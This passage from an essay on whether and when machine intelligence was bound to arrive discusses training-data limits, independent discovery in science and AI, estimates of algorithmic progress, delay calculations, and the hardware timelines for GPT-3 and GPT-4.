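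If American courts had ruled strictly on copyright, developers would still have had other options. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 to allow most copying for machine learning. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners trained small models entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text, and these performed about as well as Meta's early models of the same size. A closed web or stricter courts would probably have delayed language models and left fewer companies able to build them, but not prevented them.

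### Running out of text

AI companies have increased their use of text much faster than people write it. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*. They have since chosen a later date, partly because developers learned to reuse text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock.

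The date depends heavily on how much text companies use per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. But companies often train smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the most extreme cases at 100 times the usual ratio. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model would use up the stock with a hundredth of the computation, 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

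In a talk in December 2024, Sutskever compared data to fossil fuel. He said that there is only one internet, and that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end as people knew it. The comparison fits in that people built up the stock of text over a long time for other reasons, and AI companies are going through it quickly. But unlike fuel, text can be reused. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on the same text up to four times was almost as useful as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition fell quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined several methods, including averaging the predictions of separately trained models, to get the same result from about a fifth of the data, though only in experiments with 200 million tokens.

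For a while Sutskever seemed right about pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had predicted its own code. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The models then improved steeply during 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and does not disclose how much new or machine-written text it used. The gains show that pretraining had not reached its end, but they do not show whether the supply of human text still limits it.

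### Learning without human examples

A program can also produce its own data. In self-play, it plays a game against itself, the rules determine who won, and training makes the winner's moves more likely. Gerald Tesauro at IBM used this method in the early 1990s to train a neural network that played backgammon nearly as well as the best human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves in the board game Go and used no data from human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

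Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works in a similar way. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, and a program finds that two attempts have the right answer. Each right attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Nobody has to write out a solution. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without human examples of reasoning at this stage. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress sped up on most of its measures around the time companies adopted this kind of training, although they were also letting models compute for longer before answering.

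But DeepSeek's model had already learned from trillions of tokens of text before it began learning by trial and error. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that chose tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would almost always fail, because it would have about a 1 in 10^94 chance of writing a particular 20-token answer. Go doesn't have this problem, because even random play produces a winner. A program could perhaps begin with one-token answers and work up to harder problems, but nobody has reached the abilities of today's language models that way.

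The web was probably not necessary for machine intelligence of some kind. Children become intelligent after hearing at most about 100 million words by age 13, a tiny fraction of Chinchilla's training text, although they start with brains that evolution shaped. Self-play also worked in backgammon before most people had heard of the web. In the 2010s, the web gave a few well-funded groups a cheap way to start, which probably made machine intelligence arrive sooner.

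Training on text from the web also made AI more humanlike. Language models reproduce human knowledge and ways of writing because they learned by predicting what people wrote. A system trained only on games and proofs might be excellent at mathematics but unable to answer a letter. Learning to answer letters requires some record of how people use language, but that record could have come from books or a telephone company's files instead of the web.

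## Independent discovery as evidence

The ingredients argument also assumes that once people have computers, learning methods and data, somebody will combine them. Barnett and colleagues support this assumption with multiple discoveries, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. If Alexander Graham Bell had died in childhood, people would probably still have had telephones at around the same time, because Elisha Gray had designed one too. If most inventions are like this, few needed a particular inventor, and perhaps machine intelligence didn't either.

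Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day, 14 February 1876. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral, cryolite, and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Barnett and colleagues conclude that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once their prerequisites are in place.

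But inventors who have never heard of each other may still depend on the same source. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire. Hall and Héroult both needed cheap, powerful electric generators, which engineers had only recently developed. Whittle's 1930 engine patent was public, so German engineers could have read it. In such cases, losing one inventor would change little, but losing the shared source might stop both. Multiple discovery is therefore better evidence that an inventor was replaceable than that the conditions for the invention were bound to arise.

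### Lists of multiple discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas, lists nearly 150 discoveries made independently by more than one person. Many of the cases are convincing, such as the discovery of oxygen by Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley. Others are only loosely the same discovery. The paper credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later and built on Archimedes' work. It also pairs Immanuel Kant's 1755 account of how the solar system formed with the much more detailed one Pierre-Simon Laplace gave in 1796.

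Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further in 1961 and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his work, gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries. If Cavendish had published, they would have read his results and worked on something else, and we would know of only one discoverer. Merton also pointed out how anxious scientists are to publish first. The historian Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments, since people who race to publish must believe that somebody else is close to the same discovery.

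Merton's idea is hard to test, because he can explain any discovery that only one person made by saying that publication stopped the others. He was also more cautious than people who cite him to argue that discoveries are inevitable. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. He warned that if funders supported only one or two attempts, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought that geniuses matter, because although others would eventually make their discoveries, it would take a considerable number of less talented scientists to do so.

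Merton also doubted that people can always tell whether their own ideas are independent. Someone may read an idea, forget having read it, and years later take it for a new one. He and Elinor Barber closely studied 264 multiple discoveries. The discoverers or their supporters fought over who was first in 92% of cases from before 1700, but in only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton suggested that scientists may have come to expect others to make the same discoveries.

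### How common multiple discovery is

A list of independent discoveries doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to measure the rate. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists and mathematicians. 63% said that somebody else had published one of their results first at least once in their career, and 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%.

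Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate with better data. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein normally deposit it in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore use the database, rather than anyone's memory, to see when two teams had been working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers kept using. In 197 of 3,488 cases, or 5.6%, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year, though some of those papers may have shared an author.

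Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, looked for multiple discoveries by finding pairs of papers that later scientists repeatedly cited together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million medical and biological papers. The two papers in a pair tended to have similar wording and to appear close together in time, often back to back in the same journal issue. The method is more useful for studying multiple discoveries than for estimating how common they are. It found roughly one pair for every 2,700 papers, but it can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three later papers with available full text cite both.

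Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States granted patents to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ina Ganguli and colleagues found 1,329 decisions in such cases from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares this with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period, which gives a rate of 0.02%. He also estimates that people reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions in the following decade, but he puts little weight on this figure because he had to infer it from examiners' reasons for rejecting later applications.

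Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, got a far higher figure in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He checked the histories of about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. In 105 cases, or 55%, at least one other person had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one person had succeeded or come close. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The rate changed little over the period and was similar for electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

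Potter had to make many judgement calls about what counted as the same invention and whether people had worked independently. He excluded Thomas Hancock's process for hardening rubber, for example, because Hancock apparently started by examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But different definitions alone probably don't explain the gap between 38% and 3%. Potter studied only inventions that changed history, and important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical group.

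Clancy works out what these rates imply for an idea whose discoverer gives up. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 67% to 54% (0.98^20 to 0.97^20). For an idea important enough to raise the annual chance to 10%, that falls to 12%. Even the low rates nearly guarantee discovery in the long run if they never change. At 3% a year, an idea has about a 5% chance of still being undiscovered after a century. The same rate can therefore support the claim that a discovery was bound to happen while undermining the claim that it would happen soon.

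Clancy thinks ideas are most at risk when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them. This matters for AI, since thinking machines have always looked important but some of the methods that led to them did not. Potter replies that his sample includes inventions of this kind and still has a high rate of multiples, but he calls this only weak evidence because he didn't analyze those inventions separately.

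### Communities that were cut off from each other

War and secrecy have sometimes cut groups of scientists off from much of each other's work for years. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Alessandro Iaria and colleagues, whose study Clancy describes, found that the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike each year. If research followed a fixed path, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things.

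During the Cold War, some important results appeared on both sides. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) includes Cook's theorem among its examples of simultaneous discovery. Stephen Cook published this theorem, the starting point of the P versus NP problem, in Toronto in 1971, and Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in Moscow in 1973. But the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

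Barnett and colleagues consider societies that were separated for much longer. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, currency and a professional army. This is good evidence that some inventions are likely wherever large societies form. But the Aztecs had no iron tools, which people in the Old World had been using for more than 2,000 years. People in Mexico had also put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. So even when two societies have the same idea, how they use it can depend on accidents such as which animals live nearby.

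### The discoveries that nobody made

All these counts include only discoveries that somebody made. In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used a simple model of chance to show why this matters. Suppose 100 people work on a problem separately and each has a 1% chance of solving it. On average there will be one solution. But the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a discovery that would be made once on average will often not be made at all.

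When there are many attempts, each with a small chance of success, the number of successes follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = μ^k × e^−μ ÷ k!

P(k) is the chance that exactly k people make the discovery, μ is the average number of successes, e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. If μ is 1, the chance of no success and the chance of exactly one are both e^−1, or 36.8%, which leaves 26.4% for two or more.

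For 1,000 possible discoveries, the model predicts 264 multiples. That happens to be exactly the number that Merton and Barber studied, so their cases are easy to compare with it:

| Number of discoverers | Predicted cases per 1,000 | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

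The model fits the cases with two to four discoverers well. In the model, 368 of the 1,000 possible discoveries never happened, but someone who saw only the cases with multiple discoverers might think discovery was almost automatic.

Potter's survey gives a similar result. Under the Poisson model, the share of successful inventions with more than one inventor is 1 − μ ÷ (e^μ − 1). This equals his 38% when μ is about 0.89, which puts the chance that nobody makes a given invention at e^−0.89, or 41%. So even a rate of multiple invention that surprised Potter is compatible with about two in five possible major inventions never being made.

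The world may miss fewer discoveries than this. The model assumes that people keep working regardless of each other, but most stop once somebody publishes. Merton argued that many discoveries with one discoverer would otherwise have had more, so the true μ is probably higher than the estimate based on the count. A discovery missed in one period may also come later. If each generation has an independent 37% chance of missing it, the chance that three in a row miss it is about 5%.

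The model also gives every discovery the same μ, and the last row of the table suggests this is wrong. Eleven discoveries had six or more discoverers, while the model predicts less than one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar excess in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiple discoveries if the papers independently displaced the same older work in later citations. This definition is loose, since two papers can displace the same work without containing the same discovery. Their results support Merton's view that discoveries come more from historical circumstances than from individual genius, but the number of discoverers per case has a much longer tail than his Poisson model allows.

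Such a tail is to be expected if some discoveries attract far more effort than others. The chance that nobody succeeds is 0.7% when μ is 5 and 90% when μ is 0.1. Whether a step towards AI was inevitable therefore depends largely on how many capable people were trying to take it, and that number changed enormously between the 1970s and the 2020s.

### How long inventions wait

If inventions appear soon after they become possible, long waits should be rare. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives randomised clinical trials and experimental economics as ideas that people could have had much earlier. Other writers have suggested the wheel, the steam engine and the bicycle. Potter has since used the AI model Claude to check systematically whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier and, according to Marginal Revolution, found that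 most could not. This supports Barnett and colleagues, although a few long waits would be enough to show that invention is not automatic.

The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* argues that a long wait for an invention needs explaining only if the invention was technically possible and somebody would have paid for it. Technical possibility is hard to judge from a sketch. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs made one work, but Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built his with the materials available. The Roots of Progress warns that anyone who claims an invention came late must check every part, material and manufacturing process, because a minor detail can make the invention unreliable or too expensive.

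That standard makes a delay easier to excuse than to prove, since anyone who looks hard enough will usually find some part that was not quite ready. A survey of past inventions also includes only waits that ended, so it misses anything that people could have built in 1950 but still haven't thought of. And a wait of 20 years may look short in the history of technology, but it would move the language models of the 2020s to the 2040s.

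### Repeated discovery in AI

The strongest case of independent discovery in AI is backpropagation, the method of passing a network's error backwards. Engineers began using much the same mathematics in the early 1960s to calculate the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the general technique in 1970 as a way to analyse rounding errors in computer calculations. Paul Werbos described a similar method in his Harvard thesis of 1974 and applied it to political forecasting. David Parker worked it out at Stanford in 1982, and Yann LeCun published a closely related method in France in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

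These people seem to have worked largely independently. They were in several countries, and Linnainmaa was not thinking about neural networks. They all used calculus, but it was three centuries old and well established. If the average number of discoveries had been 1, the chance of five or more would have been only about 0.4%. That calculation exaggerates the case, since backpropagation comes up in discussions like this one because so many people discovered it. Still, it is hard to name anyone whose absence would have prevented its discovery.

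It is less clear that all five made the same discovery. Linnainmaa had an efficient way to calculate slopes, but building a learning machine also required someone who wanted to train a network with several layers. Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group had that goal, which they inherited from Rosenblatt's perceptron. The mathematics was therefore more certain to appear than its use in neural networks, and Werbos's thesis attracted little attention for years.

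Layered networks also have several origins. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Kyiv, published a method for building a network one layer at a time, and by 1971 Ivakhnenko had described one with eight layers. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari showed in 1967 how to train a layered network by gradually reducing its errors, and Fukushima introduced the neocognitron in 1980. Language and the Cold War limited contact between the Ukrainian and American researchers. But Ivakhnenko and Amari both knew about the perceptron, so their work does not show that layered networks would have appeared without Rosenblatt.

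Their networks also differed. Ivakhnenko's units computed polynomials, which he fitted by standard statistical methods. Amari's network learned from its errors, while Fukushima's original one learned without being given the right answers. The three networks count as one discovery only if "a network with many layers that learns" is a precise enough description. Western researchers mostly overlooked Ivakhnenko's and Amari's work and later developed deep networks without it. This makes both men look replaceable, but it also illustrates Merton's point that a discovery can have little effect until enough people notice it.

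Scaling laws are a much weaker example. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell predictably as training data grew. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published similar laws for language models. Their paper cited Baidu's, and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, had earlier worked on speech recognition at Baidu with some of the people who wrote the 2017 paper. The two results are better described as one line of research that continued at a second company.

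Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs produced a more independent result in 1993. They used a similar kind of curve to predict how well a program would do with a large training set from its results on small ones. Anyone who measured carefully could probably have found the pattern, but nobody decided to spend millions of dollars because of it until much later.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, spread within months. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and Google released a reasoning model in December. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, both published their own on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had kept the details of o1 secret, but it had announced that the model was trained with reinforcement learning and that its scores improved with more training and more computing time per answer. Unlike Gray and Bell, OpenAI's competitors therefore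 knew that the approach worked and had a rough idea of how to reproduce it.

DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics problems in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so it wasn't simply copying OpenAI. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If OpenAI had never built o1, somebody else would probably have built a reasoning model within a year or two. But all these companies started with transformers trained on similar kinds of text, so their similar results in 2025 are no evidence that someone else would have invented the transformer if Google's researchers had not done so in 2017.

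## How far the date could have moved

Even if other people would eventually have made every discovery behind AI, they might have taken decades longer. Hardware limits how early machine intelligence could have arrived, because nobody can train a network if the training would take the fastest computer on Earth a thousand years. Once the hardware is fast enough, money and ideas determine how much longer it takes.

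### Three funding failures

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He approved of work on automation and on models of the brain, but thought general-purpose robots and reasoning programs had failed because the possibilities they had to search multiplied too fast as problems got bigger. Britain then cut AI funding at all but a few universities. In the United States, the defence research agency ARPA, which paid for much of the field, also became less willing to fund open-ended projects in the 1970s.

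The CDC 7600, one of the fastest computers in 1973, could do at most about 3.6 × 10^7 floating-point operations per second. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their image network for five or six days on two graphics cards. At peak speeds, the same work would have taken a CDC 7600 more than a thousand years, so no grant in 1973 could have paid for that much computation.

The cuts could have delayed ideas, but they also led people to move. Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh when the Lighthill report came out. He later had trouble getting funding in Britain and went to California, where he met David Rumelhart. The two went on to work on backpropagation together, and the report may even have made that work happen earlier.

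The next collapse began around 1987. Companies had been buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and expensive computers designed to run them. The market for these computers disappeared when ordinary workstations could run the programs just as well, and the American government also cut its spending. This mostly hurt symbolic AI. Interest in neural networks was reviving, and the telephone company AT&T was paying for Yann LeCun's work at Bell Labs on reading digits.

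Hardware was still far too weak for language models. The Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of 1988, peaked at about 2.7 × 10^9 FLOP per second. Training the image network of 2012 on it would have taken 15 to 18 years, and training GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have taken 3.6 million years.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than $400 million. Its engineers built computers with many processors that reasoned by formal logic, but there was little demand for them. The project also alarmed other governments into spending more, and Britain's response, the Alvey programme, partly reversed the cuts of the 1970s. Overall, the Japanese project could have made AI arrive either earlier or later.

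The same money could have bought about 20 Cray Y-MPs, at roughly $20 million each. Running perfectly, they could have done the arithmetic to train the 2012 image network in just under a year. Nobody in 1989 had a million labelled digital photographs, or any good reason to think such a large network would work. But a government that had invested heavily in neural networks could conceivably have had good image recognition some years early. GPT-3 would still have been impossible, because training it on all 20 machines would have taken about 180,000 years.

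### Rebuilding a digit reader from 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, tested how much better LeCun's 1989 digit reader could have been with later ideas. The reader was a convolutional network with 9,760 parameters, which LeCun and his colleagues trained on 7,291 small pictures of handwritten digits. Training took 23 passes through the pictures and three days on a Sun workstation. The network then got 5.0% of 2,007 new pictures wrong.

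The original pictures seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and made 4.09% errors. He then added newer methods one after another, keeping the size of the network the same:

| Version, each including the changes above it | Errors on new pictures |
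|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 system | 4.09% |
| A measure of error better suited to choosing between ten digits | 4.38% |
| Adam, a newer method for adjusting the weights | 3.59% |
| Shifting pictures by up to one point, and 60 passes | 2.19% |
| Dropout, a simpler rule for each unit's output, and 80 passes | 1.59% |
| 50,000 training pictures instead of 7,291 | 1.25% |

The new methods alone removed about 60% of the errors. They also made training almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. That was feasible, so the hardware was good enough for this task, but the methods were missing. Dropout appeared in 2012 and Adam in 2014, about a quarter of a century after the 1989 design. More data alone cut that design's error to 2.74%.

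But Karpathy already knew which methods would work. Someone in 1989 would have had to find them by trial and error, and 100 trials of 12 days each would have kept one workstation busy for more than three years. The same trials would take about ten hours on Karpathy's laptop. A computer can therefore be fast enough to run a good method long before it is fast enough for people to find it by experiment. Karpathy also ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further in 1989 would have required a bigger computer.

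The digit reader itself could have come earlier. Processing one picture took about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, or 128,000 FLOP. Training takes roughly three times as much per picture, and LeCun's group showed the network 167,693 pictures in all, counting repeats. The total is about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, which a CDC 7600 could have done in half an hour at full speed. So people in 1973 had a machine that could train a digit reader, though it cost millions of dollars. They lacked the design, the training method and the pictures. This fits the argument in *AI Generations* (2025) that algorithms limited AI in its early decades more than computing power or data did.

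By the 1990s, slow computers may have become a bigger obstacle than missing ideas. Schmidhuber (2019) says in *Deep Learning* that his group in Munich published many of the ideas behind the later revolution within 12 months in 1990 and 1991. He is not a neutral judge of his own group's work, but to the extent that he is right, the ideas already existed and needed faster computers.

### How much computation better methods saved

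Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation is needed to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match the 2012 image network fell 44-fold by 2019. It also cites an earlier review of chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical software, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware.

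For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but replaced the model's size N and its data D with "effective" amounts that grow every year:

effective N = N × e^(a × years), and effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Here a and b measure how quickly methods improve. If a 2020 model predicts text as well as a 2016 model that was four times as large and trained on the same data, the fit counts the difference as progress. Computation is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add together. The estimated computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

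At this rate, the computation needed for the same performance would have fallen about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The computation developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so scale contributed more than methods did. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a reduction as large as 22,000-fold in their data. They also estimated that the transformer was worth 7.2 times as much computation (interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress.

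To find where such a large saving came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models and removed modern improvements one at a time. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together they saved a factor of only 7.9, including the change to the transformer from the LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

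They then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the computation used for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from switching to the transformer. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended gave a further 3.7-fold gain. All the changes together gave a 3,360-fold gain, so on a logarithmic scale these two account for ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360), or 88%.

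This makes the date look more dependent on a few discoveries than a smooth yearly rate would suggest, but it also ties the benefit of those discoveries to hardware. Someone who had tried a transformer on 1990s computers would have seen a modest gain and might have dropped it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has mostly favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help until there is enough computation to use them.

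All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, from experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP. It also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that Ho and colleagues' growth rate could be up to nine times too high, because they assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. Some of the saving came from better text, which *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found to matter more than better model designs, at least in small models.

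### What a missing method costs

If a method saves a factor k in computation, people without it need k times as much to get the same result. Suppose the computation available to them grows by a factor g every year. After t years they have g^t times as much, and they catch up when g^t = k. The delay is therefore:

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Without a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 10, the delay is 1.7 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 4) if computation grows fourfold a year. Computation for the largest models has grown at roughly that rate since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. If computation grows 1.4-fold a year, the pace of Moore's law, the delay is 6.8 years.

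| What is missing | k | Delay at fourfold growth | Delay at 1.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (Ho and colleagues) | 7.2 | 1.4 years | 5.9 years |
| The transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 352 | 4.2 years | 17.4 years |
| All measured progress (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3,360 | 5.9 years | 24.1 years |
| All measured progress (Ho and colleagues) | 22,000 | 7.2 years | 29.7 years |

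The two estimates for the transformer differ by a factor of almost 50, but at fourfold annual growth this changes the delay by less than three years. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) found that training computation doubled about every 20 months before 2010, which is 1.5-fold a year, and about every six months afterwards. Losing an important method would therefore have caused a much longer delay in the 1990s than in the 2010s.

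The formula assumes that growth continues without the missing method. That is doubtful for the transformer, because companies increased their budgets partly because language models kept getting better. If the models had been disappointing, companies might have spent less, and g would have fallen towards the rate at which chips improve. The formula also treats k as a constant, so for a method whose advantage grows with scale, k has to be the value for the system in question. Extra computation can make up for a missing method only if there is enough data to use it on.

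The formula also assumes that nobody finds the missing method, or a substitute, while everyone waits for faster computers, which makes the delay look too long. If somebody would have invented the transformer three years later anyway, the delay is at most about three years, whatever k is.

Some methods are very hard to replace with more computation. Without backpropagation, people would have had to test each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights separately, which would have taken about 58 billion times as much computation. At fourfold annual growth in computation, the delay would have been 18 years, and at 1.4-fold growth, 74 years. In practice, people would have found either backpropagation or some cruder shortcut.

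### The wait for GPT-4

Barnett and colleagues think the hardware for GPT-4 became available in 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it, and they cite this short gap as evidence that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. A rough calculation supports the 2020 date. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, could do about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At a third of that speed, one chip does 9 × 10^20 FLOP in 100 days, so training GPT-4 in that time would have taken about 22,000 chips. They would have cost roughly $300 million, less than 5% of the $6.7 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in that financial year. Nvidia could therefore have made enough chips in 2020 if a buyer had wanted them.

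But that buyer would have needed 2022 methods. If the required computation halves every eight months, matching GPT-4 with 2020 methods would have taken eight times as many chips, or about a third of Nvidia's data-centre sales for the year. The interval given by Ho and colleagues implies a range of 3 to 28 times as many, and 28 times would have been more than Nvidia sold. The two-year gap was therefore at least partly a wait for better methods.

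Another way to date the availability of compute is by how much of it developers were willing to pay for. Epoch AI starts from GPT-3 in 2020, assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year, and calculates that the largest model of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, should have used about 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 used twice that, so by this measure OpenAI was slightly early.

The answer is very different for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. In late 2012 the US government's Titan supercomputer, which cost about $97 million, reached a peak of 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At a third of that speed, it could have done all the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about a year, so the hardware existed more than seven years earlier. With the methods of 2012, though, reaching the same performance would have taken Titan more than 2,000 years, if the eight-month halving time is right.

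The claim that invention quickly follows its prerequisites depends on what counts as a prerequisite. If only hardware counts, GPT-3 came seven years late. If every idea it used counts too, the gap shrinks to almost nothing, but then the claim means little more than that people can build a thing once they know how. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that AI experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with what the available hardware allowed. With better luck in finding methods, researchers might have built a model like GPT-3 in the mid-2010s, but it is hard to see how anyone could have built one in the 1990s.

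### Forecasts of the date

If hardware largely sets the date, people who tracked hardware should have predicted it better than those who didn't. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, reasoning from the early success of symbolic programs, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The fastest computer of 1985 could do about 2 × 10^9 FLOP per second, half a million times less than Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, so Simon might have predicted a later date if he had paid attention to hardware.

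In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted that by 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would match the human brain, which he estimated at 10^13 operations per second, and that robots with human intelligence would be common within 50 years. Virginia Tech built a computer that fast for about $5 million in 2003, seven years early, but nobody knew how to make it think. Moravec later raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold.

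The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in chips to technology as a whole. In his theory, as Fisher and Severini describe it, each technology levels off but a newer one takes over, so overall growth stays exponential and leads to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. That prediction looks good now. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. But he also expected a $1,000 computer to do 2 × 10^16 operations per second by about 2020. In 2020, a V100 chip cost ten times as much and was 200 times slower.

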